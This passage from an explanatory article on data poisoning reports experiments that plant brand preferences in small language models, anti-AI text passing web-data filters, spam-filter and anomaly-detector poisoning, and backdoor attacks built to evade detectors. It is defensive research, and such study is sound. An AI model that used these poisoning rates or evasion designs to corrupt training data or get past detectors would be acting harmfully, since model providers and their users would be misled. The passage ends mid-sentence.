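In a separate experiment, the team tested the effect on models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the models on web text from the Olmo 3 dataset and mixed the poison directly into the data instead of sending it through the filters. The poison favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short questions and answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing.

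The score is the percentage of tests in which a model gives a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50 per cent, and the models trained on clean data scored between 52 and 55 before fine-tuning. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size. The poisoning rates are shares of tokens, not documents.

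| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the highest poisoning rate, the shift before fine-tuning was about the same at every model size. At the lowest rate, it grew with model size, from 3 points to 11. This may be because the larger models trained on more text, in proportion to their size, so at a fixed rate the largest trained on twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

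The two lower rates are closer than the 0.1 per cent column to what comments could achieve, because the columns give shares of tokens and the 0.13 per cent in the HalfLife estimate is a share of pages. Documents in Olmo 3's web data average about 840 tokens, and a comment of 37.5 words comes to about 50. If 0.13 per cent of documents each carried one such comment, the poison would make up somewhat less than 0.01 per cent of the tokens. At the two lower rates, the largest model's preference still moved by 11 to 19 points.

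The fine-tuning data consisted of examples of chat and safe behaviour and contained no poison. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. With so few test questions, a remaining shift of one or two points is hard to tell from chance. The researchers also tried poison written as plain prose, because a pipeline could easily filter text formatted as a chatbot conversation. The plain-prose poison worked almost as well before fine-tuning, but afterwards it had no measurable effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model (a change of −0.3 points). Part of that drop could be because the fine-tuned models were tested in a chat format, which the plain-prose poison had never used.

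This is fairly reassuring for customers who use a finished chatbot, at least about planted preferences between brands. It is less reassuring for a provider that fine-tunes a base model itself, because the base model still has the preference and the provider's fine-tuning might not weaken it as much. The models tested were also all smaller than the Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether the preference also fades at those sizes.

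### Hostile text in other pipelines

The HalfLife estimate rests on simulated comments, a public crawl and a single open pipeline. The crawlers of large AI companies may visit different pages, and their filters may be stricter or looser. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) widened the evidence by running four public pipelines on text from software that people had written to feed crawlers. Part of the text came from Poison Fountain, a protest project that serves bad training data.

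Researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked a sample by hand. Of the code documents in the sample, 66.5 per cent had a real defect, such as broken logic or the misuse of a software function. They then ran the code through the pipeline that produced the training data for StarCoder2, a model that writes programs. The pipeline accepted 93.6 per cent of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0 per cent of ordinary files from GitHub. Among the accepted Poison Fountain documents, 65.2 per cent were defective, so filtering hardly changed the proportion. The pipeline checks whether a file looks like code, and almost all of this code was valid in form. But StarCoder2 learned from public code repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the bad code there.

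Poison Fountain's prose did less well, and its pass rate depended heavily on the pipeline. The DCLM pipeline passed 0.1 per cent of it, FineWeb's passed 13.0 per cent, and C4's, which is older and simpler, passed 50.8 per cent. Most rejections came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. The text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule rejected an even larger share of real technical documentation. For another generated text, Zhang and colleagues found that changing only the page's formatting could cut FineWeb's pass rate from 92 per cent to almost zero. HalfLife's 5.5 per cent could therefore be far too high or far too low for another pipeline.

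Quality classifiers didn't help much either. DCLM's classifier alone put 42.6 per cent of the Poison Fountain prose above its threshold, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English pages from the crawl. The researchers also tested three sets of poisoned examples that earlier studies had built to attack models. These passed the pipelines at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same text.

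The team also searched real datasets for text of this kind. In Common Crawl's snapshots from January to June 2026, they confirmed 564 different documents from three hostile sources, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. They then searched more than 443 million documents from the released FineWeb dataset for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in the period they searched, and one had reached FineWeb. FineWeb's language filter had scored that page as English with a confidence of 0.985, although the text was nonsense.

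So text made to obstruct AI crawlers has entered a dataset that others train on, and this was observed rather than simulated. Still, it was one page, from a tool meant to waste crawlers' time rather than teach a model anything. The tools' own developers ran all three sources. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the material, so they can't say whether it would have had any effect.

### One judgement for the whole page

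Filters that accept or reject whole documents are by far the most common kind, according to *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a project that had a language model judge web pages line by line instead. Whole-document filtering is fast and takes little compute, which matters when there are billions of pages. But it means that a contribution passes or fails with the page it appears on. Suppose an engineer writes a careful article on bridge design, and a stranger adds two false sentences underneath. The article is long enough, clearly written and in good English, so the whole page passes, including the false sentences.

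One of the test comments in the HalfLife study claimed that gravity doesn't exist in Australia. The page carrying it passed every filter, with a quality score about 300 times the threshold for its topic. The classifier scored the page as a whole, so the comment passed with it. Some pipelines, such as Olmo 3's, repeat their best pages, which also repeats the comments on them. Scoring each line separately would give the comment its own score, but that score would still measure how well the comment was written, not whether it was true.

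The page's source code often identifies the comment section, because the site's software has to display it separately. Graf and colleagues suggest using this during extraction, either to drop comments or to filter them separately. Once extraction has turned the page into plain text, the engineer's writing and the stranger's comment are one document with one web address, and nobody can tell them apart later without a provenance record.

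## How repeated retraining turns accepted data into the standard for new data

Once a comment passes the filters and enters the training set, retraining can make it part of the standard for new data. Many systems judge each new item by what they learned from items they accepted earlier, so a hostile item that gets in can affect what gets in after it. Microsoft warned in 2019 that malicious data becomes trusted if it is well formed and there is enough of it. That warning fits this pattern but doesn't explain it. The clearest explanations come from research on spam filters, network monitors and antivirus products, much of it published between 2008 and 2010. Those systems are far simpler than a language model, so readers can follow the arithmetic step by step.

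### Spam scores that rise with the number of messages

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008. For every word it has met, it keeps a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe the calculation, which starts from

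$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. If the word has appeared only in spam, $P$ is 1, even if it has appeared only once. To avoid reading too much into a single message, SpamBayes blends $P$ with a starting guess $x$:

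$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N P(w)}{s + N}$$

$N$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ is the weight of the guess, measured in messages. The paper gives no values for $x$ and $s$, so this example uses $x = 0.5$, which favours neither spam nor legitimate mail, and $s = 0.45$. A word scores 0.50 before it appears in any training message. If it then appears only in spam, its score rises to 0.84 after one message, 0.91 after two and 0.98 after ten.

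The formula counts messages, not senders, so ten messages from one account raise a word's score as much as one message from each of ten strangers. SpamBayes also ignores words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 when it classifies a message. A word that has never appeared before therefore has no effect, but one spam message containing it is enough to make it count.

The score of a word that already appears in legitimate mail is harder to change, but not by much if the word is rare. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and the name of a small supplier appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and in no spam. The name's score is 0.01. If someone sends 101 junk messages that mention the supplier and the filter trains on them as spam, the score rises to 0.83. The same number of junk messages containing a word found in half of all mail would raise that word's score only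 from 0.500 to 0.505. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which has the same title as NIST's later catalogue, explains that an attacker can change the scores of rare words fastest because few training messages contain them, but that these words are also less likely to appear in future mail.

Nelson and colleagues tested how much damage this can do. They assumed that an organisation trains one filter on all its users' mail and retrains it periodically, for example every week. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter always learned the attack messages as spam. These labels were correct, unlike the false reports that spammers sent in the Gmail case. The attack messages did harm because they contained words that legitimate mail also uses.

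The experiment used 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. The researchers added messages containing tens of thousands of common words. With 101 of these messages, about 1 per cent of the training set, the most effective realistic version made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Most users would switch off such a filter and then see all the spam.

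The attack was larger than the figure of 1 per cent suggests. At 2 per cent of the messages, the added text contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the original dataset, or about 86 per cent of the combined total. A provider that measured the poisoning rate by the amount of text rather than the number of messages would have noticed the attack at once.

The researchers also tested a narrower attack that needs less text. They tried to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam with words that the message was likely to contain. They added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000, an addition of 6 per cent (the paper incorrectly says 16). When the attacker guessed only 30 per cent of the target's words, the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets differently, though this percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

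Nelson's 2010 dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reproduces four real emails that look suspiciously like these attacks. Three consist largely of rare words, and none advertises anything. This doesn't prove that anyone meant to poison a filter, since spammers also pad messages with odd words to get past filters that are already trained.

### Accepted points that move the normal range

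Many monitoring systems have no labels to learn from, so they learn what normal data looks like and reject whatever is too different. Kloft and Laskov analysed one of the simplest in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010). This detector represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space and computes the mean of $n$ past points. It accepts a new point if the distance to the mean is at most $r$. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector updates the mean with the points it has accepted.

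Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept an item that lies $4r$ from the mean. The detector would reject that item today, but it accepts a harmless-looking point at distance $r$ in the same direction, which pulls the mean slightly towards the target. The next point can then lie a little further out. Each point is within the detector's limits when the attacker submits it, and once the mean has moved by $3r$, the detector accepts the target too.

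How long that takes depends on what the detector does with old data. If it keeps everything, the $k$-th hostile point joins $n + k - 1$ others and moves the mean by $r/(n+k)$, so each point matters less than the one before. After $m$ points the total shift is

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+m}\right) \approx r \ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

If the detector holds the number of points at $n$ and each new point replaces an average one, every hostile point moves the mean by the full $r/n$, so $m$ hostile points move it by $m r / n$. Kloft and Laskov prove both results and show that no other choice of points would move the mean faster. The table gives the number of hostile points needed when $n$ is 1,000.

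| Shift of the mean | Detector keeps all data | Detector keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| $0.18r$ | 197 | 180 |
| $r$ | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| $2r$ | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| $3r$ | 19,086 | 3,000 |

If the detector keeps all its data, an attacker needs a very large number of points to shift the mean far. But the mean also follows legitimate change just as slowly, which defeats the purpose of retraining. Kloft and Laskov looked for a better compromise by varying which point the detector drops. Dropping the oldest point or a random one made no real difference. Dropping the point most similar to the new one looked more promising, but in simulations the shift still grew at a steady rate, which was higher when each point had more dimensions.

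The first row of the table matters most in practice. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 types of attack on web servers against real traffic recorded at a German research institute and found that the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the normal range. Over such short distances, old data gives hardly any protection. In an experiment that started with 250 training points, an attacker who controlled all the new data needed to add at most 35 per cent of that number in hostile points.

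### What happens when legitimate data keeps arriving

An attacker rarely controls all the new data. Suppose hostile points are a fixed share $v$ of the accepted data, the rest is legitimate, and the mean has already moved by $d$. A hostile point moves it a further $r/n$ outwards. A legitimate point comes, on average, from where the mean used to be, so it pulls the mean back by $d/n$. The expected change with each new point is

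$$\frac{1}{n}\left(v\,r - (1-v)\,d\right)$$

This falls to zero when

$$d = \frac{v}{1-v}\,r$$

At that distance the two pulls balance, and the shift settles there however long the attack lasts. With the same hostile share, a larger number of hostile points moves the mean faster but no farther. If 10 per cent of the accepted data is hostile, the mean moves by $0.11r$, and if 20 per cent is hostile, it moves by $0.25r$. Three-quarters of the accepted data would have to be hostile to move it by $3r$. Kloft and Laskov derive the same limit and regard it as much stronger protection than keeping all the old data.

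They then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to generate for each of the 20 attacks. The text gives a range of 5 to 20 per cent, but the table gives 5.5 to 15.2 per cent. The formula was quite accurate in a simulation of one attack, which had a predicted threshold of 15.2 per cent. The attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16. The protection this offers depends on the site. Generating 15 per cent of the traffic to a very popular website is expensive, but a quiet one may get only a few hundred requests a day, so an attacker would need far fewer.

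The balance depends on the detector continuing to accept legitimate points. Once the mean has moved towards the hostile points, some legitimate points on the far side fall outside the radius and the detector rejects them, which raises the hostile share of the data it accepts. If hostile points make up 20 per cent of arriving data and the detector starts rejecting half of the legitimate points, the hostile share of accepted data rises to a third. The mean then settles at $0.5r$ or more instead of $0.25r$, which causes more rejections. Past a certain point, this cycle can continue until the detector accepts the attacker's data as normal and flags data from real customers.

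### Poisoning that grows week by week

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a more realistic detector, which watches a whole network for floods of traffic. It uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns in which traffic on different links usually rises and falls together, and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from those patterns. The researchers used data collected every five minutes from Abilene, a research network in the United States with 12 nodes.

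In one scenario, an attacker has taken over a network node and wants to flood a route next week without setting off the alarm. This week, the attacker adds varying amounts of extra traffic to that route, so the retrained detector treats large swings there as normal. Before any poisoning, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. Adding an average of 4 per cent more traffic to the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent.

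The researchers also spread the poisoning gradually over several weeks, a strategy they call boiling frog. The detector judges each week's traffic using a model trained on the previous week's traffic, which already included some of the attacker's additions. With traffic growing by 5 per cent a week, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of going unnoticed after three weeks, double the chance in the one-week attack. Huang and colleagues report further tests with weekly growth of 1, 2, 5 and 15 per cent. The two faster rates greatly increased the number of missed floods within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to spot.

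These experiments used recorded data from a single network, and the attacker was already inside it. Some detectors are also harder to shift. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) write that learning normal behaviour from data "invites adversaries to manipulate the training data". They developed a version of the detector that gives extreme values less influence. According to Nelson's dissertation, 10 per cent added traffic significantly worsened the original detector but only slightly affected the new one.

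The formulas for the mean depend on how a system mixes old and new data, which varies among real systems. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a study of detectors that protect industrial control systems, describes periodic retraining on part of the old data blended with the new. The paper mentions a random selection from both as an alternative, but for simplicity its experiments kept all the old data and added to it, which is the mixture that slows an attacker most. A test that keeps everything may therefore make a detector look safer than it would be in a plant that discards old readings.

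### Labels that systems copy from themselves and from each other

In the running mean, legitimate data counteracts the attacker's data. That protection disappears if a model labels its own training data. Providers use this practice, called pseudo-labelling, because human labels are slow and expensive to get.

The spam filter SpamBayes, for example, combines the scores of a message's telling words into one score. It calls the message spam if that score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or below, and unsure if it is in between. If a message has only one telling word, the combined score is that word's score. Suppose the provider adds every message the filter is sure about to the next training set, using the filter's classification as the label.

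An attacker sends one spam message that mentions a new product, and the filter gives the product's name a spam score of 0.84. A legitimate message whose only telling word is that name also scores 0.84. The filter classifies this score as unsure, so it does not train on the message. If the attacker sends a second spam message with the name, the name's score rises to 0.91. The filter then classifies the next legitimate message as spam and trains on it, which raises the score to 0.93. The score keeps rising this way without further messages from the attacker, and reaches 0.98 when ten messages contain the name, eight of them legitimate.

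The example is simplified. Most messages contain other words that lower the score, and some users will move their mail out of the spam folder, which gives the filter a correct label. Nelson and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but it shows how data that a system first classified with low confidence can later be classified with high confidence without anyone checking it. The wrong label came from an attacker, and the filter produced most of the evidence for it.

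Something similar could happen with language models. The Olmo team trained its quality classifier largely on conversations with AI assistants, so the answers of earlier models helped define what counted as good text for a later one. If a provider kept rebuilding its classifier from its latest model's conversations, each model would influence which data the next one was trained on. None of the experiments described here tested whether a planted claim or a backdoor could spread that way.

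Companies also copy labels from each other. Antivirus companies have long scanned suspicious files with their competitors' products to see whether they flag them. *On the way to better testing*, a post on Securelist, the antivirus company Kaspersky's research blog, explains why this turned into copying. Magazines ranked products on hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check by hand, so testers often treated a file as malicious because several products flagged it. A company that correctly left a clean file alone could then lose points.

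A German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 products on VirusTotal flagged it. Kaspersky then ran a larger version for visiting journalists in Moscow (in January 2010, according to a Reuters report carried by the Lincoln Daily News). It made 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them, and kept uploading all 20. After ten days, other companies' products were flagging all ten of those files, and up to 14 companies flagged a single file. Later accounts differ on the details. For example, Krebs on Security (2015) wrote that the magazine had made the ten files.

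Kaspersky's result is strong evidence that false labels spread, but it doesn't show that every company copied them. Securelist concedes that aggressive automatic rules probably caused some of the detections. It doesn't report what happened to the ten files without false detections, which would have shown how often products flagged such files unprompted. ESET, a competitor, objected on its blog, WeLiveSecurity. *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) argued that antivirus companies don't generally rely on other scanners' verdicts, but it also described a test whose organisers had "validated" files by checking whether four or more scanners detected them. The two companies later accepted in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false detections can spread from one company to another.

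A rule like "four or more scanners" is sensible if the scanners work independently. If each wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean files, four particular scanners will all flag the same clean file once in 100 million cases. If three of them copy the fourth, all four will be wrong once in 100 cases. The rule can't distinguish these situations because it depends only on the number of detections.

The weakness later caused trouble outside tests, when several antivirus products began to block legitimate software in 2012 and 2013. According to IT Pro's *Kaspersky allegations*, an unknown actor had been slightly altering legitimate files and flagging them to VirusTotal. Security Affairs reported that Kaspersky's own products wrongly flagged the Steam games client, among others. In 2015 Reuters cited anonymous former Kaspersky employees who accused the company of running a secret campaign of this kind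 against its rivals. Eugene Kaspersky, its head, called the accusations "complete nonsense, pure and simple". Whoever did it, the false labels reached the customers of several companies, and the attacker didn't need access to any company's own data.

These companies copied verdicts, but it isn't clear from the accounts how many of the copied labels were used to train machine learning models. When a model does train on them, a copied verdict has the same effect as one the company reached itself.

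### What stops accepted data from becoming the standard

The process depends on the standard changing with the data, so the most direct way to stop it is to keep a fixed reference set. If the detector always measures distance from its original mean, every point it accepts lies within $r$ of that mean, and the test for new points stays the same. If a share $v$ of the training data is hostile, it can move the mean of that data by at most $v\,r$, and even an attacker who controls all the new data can't move it by more than $r$. However, if legitimate traffic changes by more than $r$, the detector rejects it until someone chooses a new reference set, which they must check is clean.

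Nelson and colleagues tried a check of this kind on SpamBayes. They trained a small filter with and without each new message and compared the two versions on 50 other messages. Every dictionary-style attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by 4.4 at most. The check caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. It failed against the attack aimed at one future message, because a reference set of past mail can't show damage to a message that hasn't arrived. The check also needs the original pool to be clean, because the 50 messages come from it.

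They also tested the opposite defence, which let the standard follow the data. The filter recalculated its thresholds for spam and legitimate mail from the current, poisoned training set. It no longer classified legitimate mail as spam, but with 1 per cent attack messages it classified almost all spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

A limit on each contributor's share still lets the standard move, but restricts how far. With a cap of 5 per cent, a single attacker can shift the running mean by about $0.05r$, slightly less than the shift needed for the closest of Kloft and Laskov's 20 attacks. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 101 messages from one account raised the score of the supplier's name from 0.01 to 0.83. If the filter counted each sender only once per word, the same messages would raise it only to 0.06.

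For copied labels, the limit has to apply to the original source instead of the company that passes the label on, so that 14 detections copied from one source count once. The limit's effectiveness depends on how well the provider can tell contributors apart. The Gmail spammers' trade in accounts and addresses shows how an attacker can get round the limit.

A provider can delay accepting new data so that it can check the data before training on it. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period, such as 24 hours, and measuring how many legitimate items the detector would wrongly reject if it learned from them. If the rate is too high, the system returns to an earlier safe state and stops updating. In their tests the normal rate was 0.1 per cent, and an alarm at 0.5 per cent worked well without going off too often. The alarm also deals with the runaway process, because the system intervenes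 before the detector rejects many legitimate points. If 10 per cent of the data is hostile and the limit is 0.5 per cent, the maximum expected shift under their formula is $0.117r$, compared with $0.111r$ if the detector accepted every legitimate point.

Waiting doesn't help unless the provider has something independent to compare the data with. Marshall and colleagues advise Microsoft's engineers to measure how training data varies from day to day and to set an alert for changes. That would catch a sudden surge of false reports. But traffic that grows by 5 per cent a week rises by only about 0.7 per cent a day, which is probably less than the normal daily variation. Comparing the data with data from a month earlier would show a rise of more than 20 per cent.

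## Why contaminated data can look the same as legitimate data

The checks described so far compare new data with a standard, such as last month's traffic or a set of mail that staff have read. Even with a clean standard, a provider has to decide which unusual items are hostile. Most methods for finding poisoned data assume that the poison differs from legitimate data in some particular way. Each assumption holds for only some attacks, and research on backdoors gives reason to expect this of any assumption.

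### A trigger as one more feature

Many of these methods borrow from robust statistics, which studies how to get good estimates from partly corrupted data. A statistician assumes that most of the data follows a distribution of a known shape, such as a bell curve, and treats points that fit it poorly as suspect. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, point out that nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so a detector has no expected number of cats in hats to compare a dataset against.

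In one experiment, researchers generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. The trained classifier associated hats with cats, so adding a hat to a picture of something else made the classifier more likely to label it "cat". The hat works as a backdoor trigger, even though each altered training example is a picture of a cat with the correct label.

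In another example, the tennis ball pictures in the unaltered ImageNet dataset make ordinary classifiers so sensitive to tennis balls that adding a small one to a picture of something else can change the answer to "tennis ball". An attacker could use this sensitivity the same way as a planted backdoor.

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function $\phi$ that gives 1 if an input has some property, such as cat ears, and 0 if it doesn't. The support of a feature is the part of the training set $S$ that has the property:

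$$\Phi(S) = \{(x, y) \in S \mid \phi(x) = 1\}$$

By this definition a trigger is a feature, and its support includes all the poisoned examples. The definition doesn't cover why those examples are in the training set. Suppose the set contains 500 pictures of cats in hats. They might come from an attacker or from a website for people who dress up their pets, and the files could be the same in both cases. A detector that uses only the files must classify them the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

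The paper supports this argument with examples, not a proof that detection is impossible. The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, although the researchers think better photo editing could hide the changes from a human. Real attackers may leave small differences that a detector can use. But the argument does show that every detector must assume something about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

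### Outliers in the data

The oldest approach is to remove unusual items before training. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five detectors of unusual items on simple two-class classifiers. Two detectors measured an item's distance from the average of its class, one of them only along the line joining the two class averages. A third measured the distance to the item's fifth-nearest neighbour. The fourth removed items that a first model fitted badly, and the fifth removed items that didn't match the main patterns in the data. Each detector discarded the most unusual 5 per cent of each class, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data.

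None of the earlier attacks tested got past these detectors. The researchers then designed new attacks with the detectors in mind, which raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3 to 24 per cent and that of a film review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent. The attack on the spam filter, which learned from 4,137 emails, used about 124 poisoned messages.

The attacks succeeded partly because the poisoned items resembled each other. If a detector looks for items without close neighbours, a group of similar poisoned items will pass, since each has the others as neighbours. Such a group will also pass a detector that removes badly fitted items, because fitting ten similar items reduces a model's training error more than fitting one. Microsoft's remark that malicious data becomes trusted if there is enough of it could therefore be true even without retraining. Detectors based on class averages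 are harder to mislead, since 3 per cent of the data can't move an average far, so the attackers kept their items within the permitted distance of the average.

An attacker can keep contaminated items close together with little loss of effect. Koh and colleagues prove that, for common types of two-class model and under certain conditions, copies of two different items can affect the model in any way that a larger variety of items could.

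The setting favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any readable sentence, so a person could have spotted some of them. The error rate barely changed on the dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, which fits an earlier mathematical result that two of the detectors together limit the damage on that dataset at low poisoning rates. Koh and colleagues mention a suggestion that a dataset's resistance to poisoning depends on how well separated its classes are and how many numbers describe each item. The handwriting data had 784 numbers per item and the film reviews had 89,527.

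### A separate cluster inside the model

Other detectors require the defender to train a model on the suspect data and record its internal representation of each example, which is the list of numbers its last layer uses to compute the answer. After ordinary backdoor attacks, the representations of examples in the attacker's chosen class form two clusters, one legitimate and one poisoned. A likely reason is that the model has to ignore everything else in a poisoned picture and rely on the trigger, so the trigger produces a very strong signal.

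Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and checks whether one looks suspicious. SCAn and SPECTRE are more recent refinements.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested all four on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They used six attacks from earlier work and designed two more to avoid creating a separate cluster, one with a trigger blended into the whole image and one with small patches. Each attack used 150 images to plant the backdoor, about 0.3 per cent of the training set. The two new attacks also altered other images, 150 in the blended attack and 300 in the patch attack, but the table does not count these as poison.

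| Detector | Poison removed, six earlier attacks | Poison removed, new blended attack | Poison removed, new patch attack | Clean images removed when there was no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% | 15% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% | 1.5% |

SPECTRE worked well against the earlier attacks, removing only 0.2 per cent of the clean images along with the poison. But after it cleaned the data from the two new attacks and the researchers retrained the model, the triggers still worked on 69 and 95 per cent of test images.

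This kind of disguise has limits. When Qi and colleagues planted the backdoor with 1,000 images instead of 150, and altered more of the further images in proportion, the trigger became more prominent in the data and the attacks were much easier to detect. Using very few poisoned images didn't hide an ordinary attack either, as SPECTRE still found 84 per cent of the poison in a set with only 50 such images. Before any cleaning, the new blended attack worked on 77 per cent of test images, compared with 89 per cent for the ordinary version. The poison was hard to find but not identical to the clean data, as some difference remained when the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best possible dividing line. An attacker who also controls the training can hide the difference more completely.

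### A small or simple trigger

Some scanners assume that a trigger is small. For each class, they search for the smallest change that makes a model put any picture into that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor. A hat used as a trigger evades these scanners because it is a fairly large, ordinary object.

Small triggers also exist in models that nobody has attacked. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, all trained normally on clean data. Every model had at least one, and existing scanners found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture changed the answer to the chosen class for about 94 per cent of 50,000 test images. A planted trigger used for comparison covered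 4.6 per cent of the picture. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the result for 90 per cent of test reviews.

Tao and colleagues trace these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, which fits the view that a trigger is just another feature. However, they found the triggers by searching with full access to the finished models. A pattern found this way may not appear in any training example, leaving nothing to remove from the data. So even if a scanner correctly finds a weakness, that may not be evidence that anyone poisoned the model.

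There is also no lower limit on trigger size that would work for all data. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analysed attacks that shift some inputs by a fixed amount $\eta$ and give them a chosen label. If a share $\rho$ of the data is poisoned, the model learns from the mixture

$$\mu^{poi} = (1-\rho)\,\mu^{cl} + \rho\,\mu^{bd}$$

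where $\mu^{cl}$ is the distribution of clean data and $\mu^{bd}$ that of the poisoned data. The attack's success depends on $\rho$, on the size and direction of the shift, and on the clean data. A shift works best in the direction in which clean examples become rare fastest. If the clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, the shift can be arbitrarily small. For example, suppose that every photograph from a company's cameras has a pure black border. A border that is very slightly grey would be invisible to a person but never occur in clean data, so a model could learn it as a signal.

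### Harm to accuracy

A defender can also judge data by its effect on the model rather than by its appearance. Nelson and colleagues tried this on SpamBayes by comparing filters trained with and without each new message. The method assumes that poisoned examples don't improve a model's accuracy on clean data and usually reduce it. Its advantage is that the defender doesn't need to know anything about the trigger.

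This assumption doesn't hold for the cats in hats. A correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat probably helps a model recognise cats, and the harm appears only when someone adds a hat to another picture. Researchers call attacks with correct labels clean-label attacks. The check also fails if the test data doesn't cover what the attack affects, as Nelson and colleagues found with the attack on one future email.

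Even so, a method that relies on this assumption was one of the better ones that Khaddaj and colleagues compared. They tested it against eight attacks, four with false labels and four with correct ones. In seven cases, it restored the model's accuracy on pictures with the trigger to at least 82 per cent. In the eighth, which used correct labels and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, accuracy reached only 71 per cent.

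### The strongest feature in the data

The assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues prefer is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they consider many models, each trained on a random subset $S'$ of the data. The output $f(z; S')$ measures how strongly a model favours the label that the dataset gives to example $z$. The output function of a feature is the average of this number over examples with the feature, for models whose training data contained exactly $k$ such examples:

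$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \Phi(S)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[f(z; S') \,\middle|\, |\Phi(S')| = k,\ z \notin S'\right]\right]$$

The condition $z \notin S'$ means that the model has never seen the example on which it is tested, so it can't simply have memorised the label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A few pictures of a rare dog breed greatly improve a model's answers about that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Another picture with grass in it changes very little. Adding up the steps from 0 to $p$ examples gives the total change:

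$$\sum_{k=0}^{p-1} s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(p) - g_\phi(0)$$

Suppose that without any poisoned pictures, the model's output for pictures with the trigger is −4, a clear rejection of the attacker's label. If 100 poisoned pictures raise the output to 6, the average strength of the trigger is 0.1 per picture. If 100 pictures with grass raise the output from 3.0 to 3.1, the average strength of grass is 0.001 per picture. A backdoor that works with few examples must therefore be strong for at least some values of $k$.

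The researchers' formal assumption is a little more demanding. Each of their models sees a share $\alpha$ of the training set, usually half. If the trigger appears in $p$ examples, they assume that

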